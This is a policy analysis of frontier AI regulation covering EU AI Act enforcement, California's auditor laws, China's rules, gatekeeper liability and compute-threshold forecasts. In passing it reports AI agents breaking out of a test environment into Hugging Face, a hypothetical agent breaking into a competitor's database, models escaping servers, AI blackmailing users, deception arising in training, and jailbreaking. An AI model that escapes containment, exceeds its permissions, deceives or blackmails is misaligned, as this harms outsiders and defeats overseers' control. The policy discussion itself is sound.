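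Ten months is much shorter than the years that formal standards take. The experts saved part of that time by leaving decisions to developers, who still choose many of their own risk thresholds and then explain them to the Commission. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) defends this kind of sequence. It recommends that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier models be safe and secure, and let regulators replace them with specific rules as knowledge improves. A detailed testing protocol is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to follow its wording rather than reduce risk. A principle lasts longer and lets developers, who currently know the most about safety methods, try different ones.

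The approach depends on supervision, so Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles and to build up their own expertise urgently. Otherwise, each company decides for itself what "safe" means. SB 53 shows how little a principle can require without such supervision. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

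### Too few inspectors

The Commission had been preparing to enforce the AI Act for two years when its powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. It had appointed the Act's scientific panel only that June. The panel's 60 experts advise on frontier models and their risks, and can warn the Commission about a dangerous model. In September, The Indian Express reported that the AI safety unit in the responsible office had only about 40 people. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, blamed the politicians: "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later."

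Whether 40 people are enough depends on their task. If they concentrated on five frontier developers, there would be eight for each company. Eight people would be a reasonable number to read safety reports and ask follow-up questions, but few to design and run tests on every new model. The EU has since amended the Act to provide more resources. Money solves only part of the problem, because regulators must compete with developers to hire people who can test frontier models.

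Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI, an idea they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators write requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They compete on cost and convenience, while the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. The government audits the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

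Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needs a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would award the licences. At first they would apply a general standard, roughly that testing must give high confidence that determined attackers cannot get the model to help them produce dangerous toxins. The experts would make the standard more specific as they learned which tests work. The testing companies could change their methods whenever a new attack appeared, without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee.

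Private verification would appeal to a slow government because investors would pay for much of the research into testing, and the government would have fewer organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark imagine it supervising five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Having fewer organisations to watch is mostly not an advantage with frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market of two or three developers can hardly support several competing regulators. Losing one client could ruin a testing company, which gives it a strong reason not to upset that client. Private verification therefore suits the many businesses that use AI better than the few that develop frontier models, unless the testing companies can also earn money elsewhere.

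### Who checks the verifier

Hadfield and Clark point to two earlier failures of private verification. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high marks to securities that later collapsed. The law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX. Before two of the planes crashed, inspectors had warned that supervision was inadequate. The rating agencies failed even though, unlike Boeing, they were separate from the companies they assessed, so formal independence is not enough. A government still needs some of the specialists it was trying to do without, because it has to be able to tell good verification from bad.

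California has begun to build such a system. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how they qualify and when they lose their status, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The second, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

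Neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier. SB 813 makes this explicit, though it gives companies a modest reason to volunteer, since a court can consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of corruption, but a verifier could still go easy on a client in the hope of another contract.

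AB 1405 forbids auditors from taking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit, making it harder for a company to reward a favourable report. The final version lets the state investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer cases to the attorney general, which also takes staff. The state agency responsible estimated that an earlier form of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis *AB 1405* (2025).

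A draft of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the requirement was dropped. Business groups argued that there were hardly any qualified auditors and no agreed rules for their work. The objection has some force, but it is also circular, because few people will train as auditors until developers have to hire them. Illinois has created that demand by requiring annual audits, and the federal draft of June 2026 would have required developers to use a licensed verifier twice a year. SB 813 and AB 1405 instead start by defining the profession.

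Anthropic, which would itself be evaluated, has suggested a way to loosen the financial tie. According to the analysis of SB 813, the company asked governments in a June 2026 policy proposal to fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of money, so that no single developer controls an evaluator's income. The proposal would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. Both ideas address the rating agencies' problem more directly than a ban on payment by results.

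California's remedy will also take a long time to set up. The criteria under SB 813 are due almost 16 months after the bill's signing, and the register under AB 1405 is due to open almost 28 months after that bill's signing. Verifiers may eventually react to a new capability faster than a legislature, but California will wait about as long for the verification system as Europe waited for enforceable rules on general-purpose models after adopting the AI Act.

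### Delay by choice

When Newsom signed SB 813, State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The difference matters because delegation, codes of practice and extra inspectors help only a government that wants to act. One way to tell whether an institution is unable or unwilling is to see how quickly it moves when it wants the result.

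The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI shows that European institutions can pass AI legislation in well under a year. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the law was published eight months later. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication under the same legislative procedure. Amending a law is easier than writing one, and legislators were under pressure because the high-risk duties were about to start. The Omnibus mostly postponed rules, although it also added the ban on sexual deepfakes.

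The missing standards gave legislators a practical reason to postpone, since companies would have had to guess what inspectors wanted. But Article 41 of the AI Act already allowed the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations missed their deadline. The Commission lacked the expert staff to do this, which limited the options, but postponing was still a choice to give everyone more time instead of finding the staff.

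Competitiveness also influenced the decision. The Indian Express attributes the slow implementation of the AI Act partly to fears that regulation would put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron had warned in early 2025 that if those two countries had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best rules in the world but "we won't be regulating anything". The Commission's proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, up to a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which removed an incentive for companies to prolong the committees' work, since delaying the standards would no longer delay the law.

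Unwillingness is easier to see in Washington. Besides revoking Biden's order, Trump has said that regulation would hurt innovation and help China. At the United Nations in September 2026, he rejected global control of AI, calling it a "globalist scheme". His opposition does not fully explain why Congress has not acted. The Thune and Klobuchar bill did not pass under Biden either, although he supported some AI regulation. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold, a handful of reluctant senators can also stop a bill.

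Some governments would act if others did. The Indian Express reported that, after a meeting outside Brussels in September 2026, European commissioners were asking whether stricter rules would harm Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Many countries are waiting to see what the United States and China do, and each of those two is wary of giving the other an advantage. The procedural remedies do not help here, because a government worried about falling behind needs some assurance that its rivals will accept similar limits.

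Waiting can also be sensible while nobody knows which dangers are real. That is a better argument for postponing detailed duties than for postponing reports and tests, which produce the knowledge the government says it is waiting for. Revoking the American reporting order, for example, took away one of regulators' main sources of information.

### What China's speed cost

China shows how fast a large country can regulate AI when its government wants to. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Seven government bodies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The equivalent figure for the European Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models is 1,341 days.

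The measures are administrative rules issued under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, so no legislature had to vote on them. The public had 30 days to comment. Regulators could also build on earlier rules. Hadfield and Clark describe a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which grew largely out of concern for the party-state's control of online discussion and created a register where companies disclose details of their systems.

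Technical standards followed quickly too. By early 2024 a national committee had turned the measures into numerical tests. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking its model's answers, plus at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should not. Hadfield and Clark consider this much clearer guidance than Western standards bodies have produced, but nobody yet knows how the tests affect the systems' quality and cost. A fixed test is also easy to prepare for, and a model that refuses the right questions about politics may still be dangerous in other ways.

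Companies and academics won changes to the draft during a consultation of only thirty days. The draft would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which is close to impossible with text from the open internet. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and fines specific to the measures. But citizens had no elected legislature through which to contest the requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values". Hadfield and Clark note that some observers think China's approach mainly appeases industry and gives the public little real protection.

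The regulator also reduced the scope. The final measures cover services offered to the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than its public chatbot and use it internally without the measures covering that model. This scope is reasonable for controlling what chatbots tell Chinese users, but a rule for frontier developers has to apply before public release, when only the company knows what the model can do.

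China's four months are therefore more fairly compared with Italy's order against ChatGPT than with the whole AI Act, because in both countries a single authority used existing law against a public service. Italy's authority acted just as quickly, in a democracy whose courts could review the decision. Fast regulation requires an agency that already has the legal power and is willing to use it, not a one-party state. Both agencies also saved time because the product was already in public view.

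## Why a few developers can serve as a point of control

The developer of a frontier model can test, change or withhold it before anyone else has a copy. This makes the developer an obvious target for regulation, but whether one company should answer for what other people do with its product is a separate question. Legal scholars worked on that question long before AI, mostly in finance. For example, when a company defrauds its investors, the state can punish the managers and also hold liable the accountants who approved the false figures.

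Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called the accountants' position gatekeeper liability. A gatekeeper in this sense is neither the main author of the misconduct nor its main beneficiary, but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman proposed four conditions for enforcing law this way, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
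- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the harm to innocent people, such as honest clients whose accountants start treating them as suspects. Few arrangements pass all of these tests easily. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls such regimes difficult to justify because supporters must show that adding a gatekeeper deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the individuals and companies directly responsible.

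A frontier developer fits Kraakman's description when a customer asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, because the customer is the wrongdoer and the developer can refuse. The description doesn't fit what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI had no customer to refuse, and it was the source of the risk because it had built and was running the system that did the damage. The case for controlling developers differs between these two roles, and it is considerably stronger when the developer is the source.

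### Misuse by customers

The threat of prison deters some fraudsters, but it works much less well when the police cannot find the offender. Zittrain describes how the internet let individuals do substantial harm from a distance with little risk of identification, which led governments to turn to the companies that carried or hosted the material. AI agents make identification harder still. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a US order that directs enforcement at whoever deploys an agent. Prosecutors have to establish afterwards who deployed it, on what authority it acted and which systems it had permission to enter. Ordinary sanctions work well enough against a student who cheats on an essay, but penalties are weakest against the worst misuse, because no sentence is proportionate to causing a pandemic and some attackers expect to die anyway.

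Developers already block some dangerous uses without any legal order, partly to protect their reputations. Scholars have long disputed whether reputation is enough to keep Wall Street firms honest. In his 2001 article *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy argued that a bank or accounting firm weighs what it gains from approving bad securities, such as fees and future business, against what it loses if investors find out. He thought it odd that scholars so readily trusted reputation to keep a company's bankers honest, but not the company itself.

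An AI developer faces much the same calculation. It earns money from the user, while the harm often falls on someone who is not a customer and may never learn which model the attacker used. Its incentive to prevent misuse is strongest when the misuse is spectacular, because a terrorist attack planned with its chatbot could ruin the company. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the damage could be far larger. Fraud and other harms spread over many victims may barely affect its reputation.

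Kraakman's requirement of reliable prevention is the hardest to meet. A developer that sells access through its own servers can refuse a request, close an account and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users can get around even a very good safeguard by jailbreaking the model, which means tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. And if a rival's equally capable model accepts the request, the first developer's refusal delays the wrongdoer by only a few minutes. A rule therefore has to bind every developer whose model has the dangerous ability, which is feasible with ten companies but not once anyone can download such a model.

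Regulators lose a point of control when an activity no longer depends on a few businesses, as happened with file sharing. Before the internet, Zittrain explains, copying music or films on a large scale required substantial investment in equipment and distribution, so there was usually a business to sue. File-sharing software then let millions of people copy from one another, and later versions needed no central service that a court could shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but Zittrain judges that its defeat had no practical effect on how people obtained or used the software. The present control over AI similarly depends on the equipment being expensive.

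Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for the developer, which already processes every request and can add automated screening at little extra expense. Deciding what to block is harder. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. A developer could act as all three. Turning people away costs the least, but a thief and the engineer repairing a bank's software may ask the same question about the same flaw. Telling them apart requires a chaperone's closer attention, and therefore more reading of private conversations.

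Regulating users instead of developers also imposes burdens, and they may be heavier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in important decisions. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed both documents before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Putting the duty on developers spares those businesses the paperwork, but it also gives developers a public power. *The New Gatekeepers*, which studies firms that regulators enlist to police other firms, describes this approach as promising for agencies with few resources but warns of an "expansive area of unaccountable authority" if it is poorly designed. For instance, a researcher whom a developer wrongly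 bans may have nowhere to appeal.

Poorly designed liability can also punish a company for looking for risks. In the 1990s, two American courts considered online services that had carried defamatory posts. CompuServe won because the court believed it could not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy, which did screen its message boards, lost, and the court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to screen less. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, but AI law could repeat the mistake. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer should count as knowing about any risk its own assessments have identified. That is reasonable, since manufacturers already have to design against foreseeable misuse, but on its own it would give a company a reason to assess less. Requiring every frontier developer to run these assessments would remove that incentive.

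### Harm from the developer's own models

Kraakman's conditions concern when to involve a bystander. A company whose own system causes harm is not a bystander, so a government does not first have to show that punishing somebody else would fail. Even proposals that favour developers reflect this distinction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating companies from tort claims when users misuse their models, but keep them liable for their own use of a model, including when a model escapes from the company's servers and harms outsiders.

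The practical argument for regulating developers is that nobody further down the chain can control some of the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive, for example, would develop during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. Users might also be the victims, and a rule on the proper use of AI does nothing for someone whose AI system is blackmailing them. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, add that developers, unlike their customers, can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They compare developers with large banks, which governments regulate at the source because so many other businesses would fail with them. If thousands of products rely on one model, a defect in it reaches all of them.

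Regulators can set rules for developers and still regulate users. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a drug company has to prove that its medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. The comparison slightly overstates what AI developers can prove, because drug companies have established methods of trial. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's dangerous abilities are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge. Developers are better placed than anyone else to find and fix such problems, but they may still fail. They can, however, reliably decline to train a model, or switch it off while they hold the only copy.

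Many incidents will not fit either role neatly. Suppose a customer asks an agent to collect prices from a competitor's website, and the agent breaks into the competitor's database to get them. The customer didn't ask for a break-in, and the developer didn't know about the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the American order does not address how to divide responsibility when several people contributed to what an agent did. Because prosecutors may find no employee who intended or foresaw the harm, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests treating a company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing as reckless, though this would require changes to both civil and criminal law. A regulator can avoid part of the problem by requiring precautions in advance, since proper testing would help prevent the break-in regardless of who is later to blame.

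### How few there are

In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies producing frontier systems in the United States, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The range is wide because no clear line separates frontier developers from the rest. Two lists from the same year each name six companies, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on both. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), which discusses the American market, adds Amazon and Microsoft. Ritchie and colleagues, who consider the whole world, add xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The disagreement hardly matters for regulation, because a regulator could assign a team to each of the eight companies.

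Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, provide a way to estimate how many developers could compete at the largest scale. Their "largest model share", *s*, is the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the biggest training run. If all the year's training together uses *T* operations, the biggest run uses *sT*. For *k* developers each to train one model of that size, they need *ksT* operations between them, which cannot exceed *T*. Therefore

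*k* ≤ 1/*s*.

At most two developers can train at that scale if the share is 0.5, and at most 20 if it is 0.05. Kumar and Manning's data, which come from the research group Epoch AI and cover notable released models, give the following limits.

| Year | Largest model | Share of the year's training compute | Most developers possible at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% | 2 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 15% | 6 |
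| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% | 2 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | about 10% | 10 |

The share has moved up and down too much to show a trend. The formula 1/*s* gives only an upper limit, because it treats computing power as if anyone could buy it. The real number is smaller when one company owns most of the chips. The formula also ignores developers just below the top. In 2023 there was enough computing power for only two training runs as large as Gemini Ultra's, yet 11 released models were within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16 such models a year, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. The number of companies should be lower, because one developer can release several large models in a year. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability, because a developer with better methods can match a rival that spends more.

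Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, naming xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals. Corrigan, writing a month later, expected the industry to become more concentrated. He pointed to OpenAI, which needed so much computing power after ChatGPT's success that it accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft in January 2023. In return, Microsoft got a large share of OpenAI's profits and an exclusive cloud contract. Both forecasts could be right if more companies train large models but depend on the same few backers.

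Corrigan regards concentration as a problem. He warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses, and he wants policies that help new companies enter the market. If those policies worked, regulators would have more developers to watch. A government that relies on there being few developers therefore has a reason to neglect competition, even though it also enforces antitrust law.

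### Chips, clouds and app stores

A government could also work through other concentrated parts of the industry, namely the companies that make chips, rent out computing power or distribute finished products. The table compares them on how few they are, what they can see, what they can stop and how precisely they can do it.

| | How few | What they can see | What they can stop | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
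| Chip makers | A few designers and manufacturers | The buyer, but seldom the use | New sales, not the use of chips already sold | Poorly, since the same chips serve harmless projects |
| Cloud providers | Three with about two-thirds of the world market in early 2024 | The customer and the size of the job | Work on their own machines | By customer or job, not by what a model can do |
| Frontier developers | Five to ten in the United States in 2025 | Training, test results and use through their own service | Training, release, accounts and single requests | Very precisely, until the weights leave the company |
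| App distributors | A few app stores and software suites | The product, but not most conversations | Listing and default placement | By product |

Chip makers are at the start of the AI supply chain, so restricting chips can prevent a model from being built. But these restrictions are crude, because a seller may have no reason to suspect that a chip will be used for AI. In 2012, for example, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew attention to modern AI, on processors designed for video games. The main advantage of chip restrictions is that a government can use them to reach developers outside its jurisdiction. In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips without having to inspect Chinese laboratories.

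Cloud providers can see more. According to Corrigan, Amazon had 31% of the market in February 2024, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. They also meet part of Kraakman's hardest condition unusually well, because customers who move a large project to another cloud have to rebuild software and sometimes pay exit fees. But the richest developers can avoid the cloud by building their own data centres, as Meta did in 2024 at a cost of about $27 billion. A provider can also have a stake in the developer it is supposed to police. Under the 2023 deal, Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, so it would have lost that return by cutting OpenAI off.

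App distributors come last, and they can remove a product that breaks the law. Developers can still reach customers through their own websites, though they reach fewer people that way. Removing an app also doesn't affect a model that a company uses only internally.

Developers do best in this comparison because only they can connect a dangerous ability with a particular model and act on that model without disrupting anyone else's work. The other companies are more useful as a check on developers. For instance, a cloud provider's report of a very large computing job could reveal a developer the regulator had never heard of. The check is weaker where one company has several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through Android phones, so a report from its cloud business about its own laboratory would hardly be independent.

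### Few companies, but in two countries

The strongest objection to this form of control is that most governments have little direct power over the companies, because the leading developers are mainly in the United States and China. A regulator in Paris or Nairobi can easily identify these few companies but has no power to enter their offices. Macron was describing this problem when he warned that Europe might have the best rules and nothing to regulate. California, where several of the companies have their headquarters, is in some ways better placed to regulate them than most countries are.

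Other governments bargain mainly with access to their markets. A developer will accept a country's conditions for selling there as long as the market is worth more than compliance costs. The rules of a large enough market can also spread abroad, because a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain separate versions of a product. This is called the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on products sold around the world.

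Ritchie and colleagues doubt there will be a London effect. The British market is much smaller, and a company facing requirements it does not already meet might leave. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but a year later the government had not done so. Ritchie and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that it feared losing foreign investment. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that some of the companies he dealt with were outspending the entire British state on innovation, and that working with them called for "a sense of statecraft".

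The UK does have some advantages beyond its market. Google DeepMind is based in London, and developers let the government's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute) test their models. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the institute for working as fast as a technology startup. But developers can withdraw this access because the testing is voluntary. Ritchie and colleagues recommend binding rules that build on developers' existing voluntary commitments and on the EU's requirements. A company that already complies with the EU's requirements would then have little reason to leave the UK, so the UK could gain some of the EU's bargaining power despite its smaller market.

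EU regulators can block a model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and order changes to it, according to The Indian Express. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT suggests that the threat of blocking can work, since OpenAI changed the service to return to a single European country. But those changes were modest, and a company might respond differently if told to retrain its best model.

How much European rules protect people elsewhere depends on what the rules require. A developer can turn on a content filter only for users in Europe. Safety testing is harder to confine to Europe if the developer sells the same model everywhere, because any defect found in a test for the European Commission is also present in the American product. The developer could still release the model in the United States first and fix it later for Europe.

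Market access gives a government little leverage over a model that is not for sale. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so the intrusion at Hugging Face fell into what The Indian Express called a murky area for enforcement. Legislators could narrow the exemption, but the threat of losing access to the European market would still not affect a developer that serves only its home market. Blocking a model in Europe also would not stop an attacker abroad from using it against a European hospital, while the hospital's own security staff would be unable to use it. Ritchie and colleagues similarly argue that overly strict British rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk worldwide.

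Even the US and Chinese governments each have authority over only some of the frontier developers. The US government can order tests at OpenAI, for example, but not at DeepSeek. Binding duties would cover all the leading developers only if both governments imposed them. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in September 2026, but did not agree on safety protocols.

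## How a law singles out frontier developers

A law that applies only to frontier developers has to define them. A list of today's companies would leave out next year's newcomers, so legislators have looked for a measurable feature that the leading developers share and most other companies lack. The usual choice is training compute. A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in American state laws. Other thresholds use a company's revenue or research budget. All of these are proxies for danger, which nobody can yet measure well enough to put in a statute, and they become less accurate as the technology and the industry change.

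### A line in operations

Compute is a practical measure because developers have to reserve chips and so can estimate it before training begins, and because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Kumar and Manning cite earlier work that recommends compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two such thresholds in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. One covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the other data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a data centre of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need about a month. The data-centre threshold therefore identified the places where a developer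 could train a covered model.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, also used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Critics objected that the bill would cover ordinary models as computing got cheaper. Legislators responded by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. The amount of compute needed to meet that condition rises as prices fall, without any further amendment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4.

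Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because a small office needs some way to decide which of the many general-purpose models to examine.

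Fixed lines stay put while the frontier moves. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If *g* is the annual growth factor, the largest runs become ten times larger in

log 10 / log *g*

years, which is 1.7 years for *g* = 4 and 1.4 years for *g* = 5. At that rate the American line is roughly the European one with a delay of a year and a half.

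### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with all the computing power the world devotes to AI and work down to individual models.

They first estimated how fast the total would grow. Data on past training suggested 6.3-fold a year, and another researcher's forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an estimate of (3 × 3.4 + 6.3)/4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.

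Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2023 to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Each tenfold size band received roughly ten times as much compute as the band below it. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of the total. Kumar and Manning filled each band with randomly chosen models until they had used up its compute, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

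| Year | Released by year's end, above 10^25 | Released by year's end, above 10^26 | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median forecast, three models are trained with more than 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. The European threshold would then be less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training run.

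The last column shows what would happen if the threshold moved with the frontier. For instance, a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new one that used at least a tenth as much compute. This column counts only new models, while the counts for fixed thresholds also include old ones, so a fair comparison uses the yearly increase in those counts. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, against 15 near the frontier. A regulator could plan its staff around a steady 15 a year. It could also cover only models that used at least about a third as much compute as the largest, which would capture six to eight a year.

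A model can fall below a moving threshold without becoming any safer. If it can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after another company trains a larger model. Kumar and Manning therefore say that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier. Moving thresholds are also harder for companies to plan around, because a developer starting a run of several months may not know where the threshold will be when the run ends. To set the threshold, the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

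The forecast has matched the data reasonably well so far. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside their 90% ranges, but this is weak evidence because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The 2024 result is better evidence because the only data they used from that year was the size of the largest model. Their median forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI recorded 24. Epoch AI's database probably leaves out some less prominent models, but it also includes some that will never go on sale in Europe or may not count as general-purpose, so the AI Act could cover fewer models than the database lists.

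By April 2025 Epoch AI had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, there would be about 90 by the end of 2026, within the forecast range of 51 to 119.

Fewer models than expected seem to have crossed the higher threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's guide to the Illinois law of 2026, reports that "only a handful" of models exceed 10^26. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026 is 12 to 38, which is more than a literal handful. The comparison is loose, because a handful isn't a count and the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Developers may also have found other uses for their chips that improve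 a model as much as a larger training run would.

### What o1 changed

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of a model called o1. OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning to build it, rather than on the much larger training run that many people had expected to produce the next advance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This taught o1 to work through a question at length before replying. Google, DeepSeek and most other frontier developers soon adopted the approach.

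Reasoning models of this kind weaken compute thresholds in two ways. First, they perform better when they use more computing power after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A customer who pays for more thinking time can therefore get a more capable system, while the model's training compute, and so its legal status, stays the same.

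Reasoning also lets small models catch up with older, larger ones. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

A rough calculation supports them. A paper from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though the figure could be wrong. Caputo gives about 15 trillion tokens as the training data of leading models. With the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, the first stage of training would have taken

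6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This figure is less than a tenth of the American threshold and just under the European one. It leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, which industry observers put at 10% to 20% of a model's total compute in 2025. At a 10% share, o1-mini's total would be 10^25 FLOP, exactly the European threshold, and at 20% it would be about 12% over. Whether the AI Act's presumption applied would therefore have depended on a percentage that nobody outside OpenAI knew.

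In early 2025, Caputo thought that this first stage, known as pretraining, might be reaching its limits. One estimate put the world's stock of usable text at around 300 trillion tokens, and several developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. If progress came from reasoning instead, more companies might reach the frontier by different routes, and a regulator could no longer be sure which few to watch. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about the limits of pretraining.

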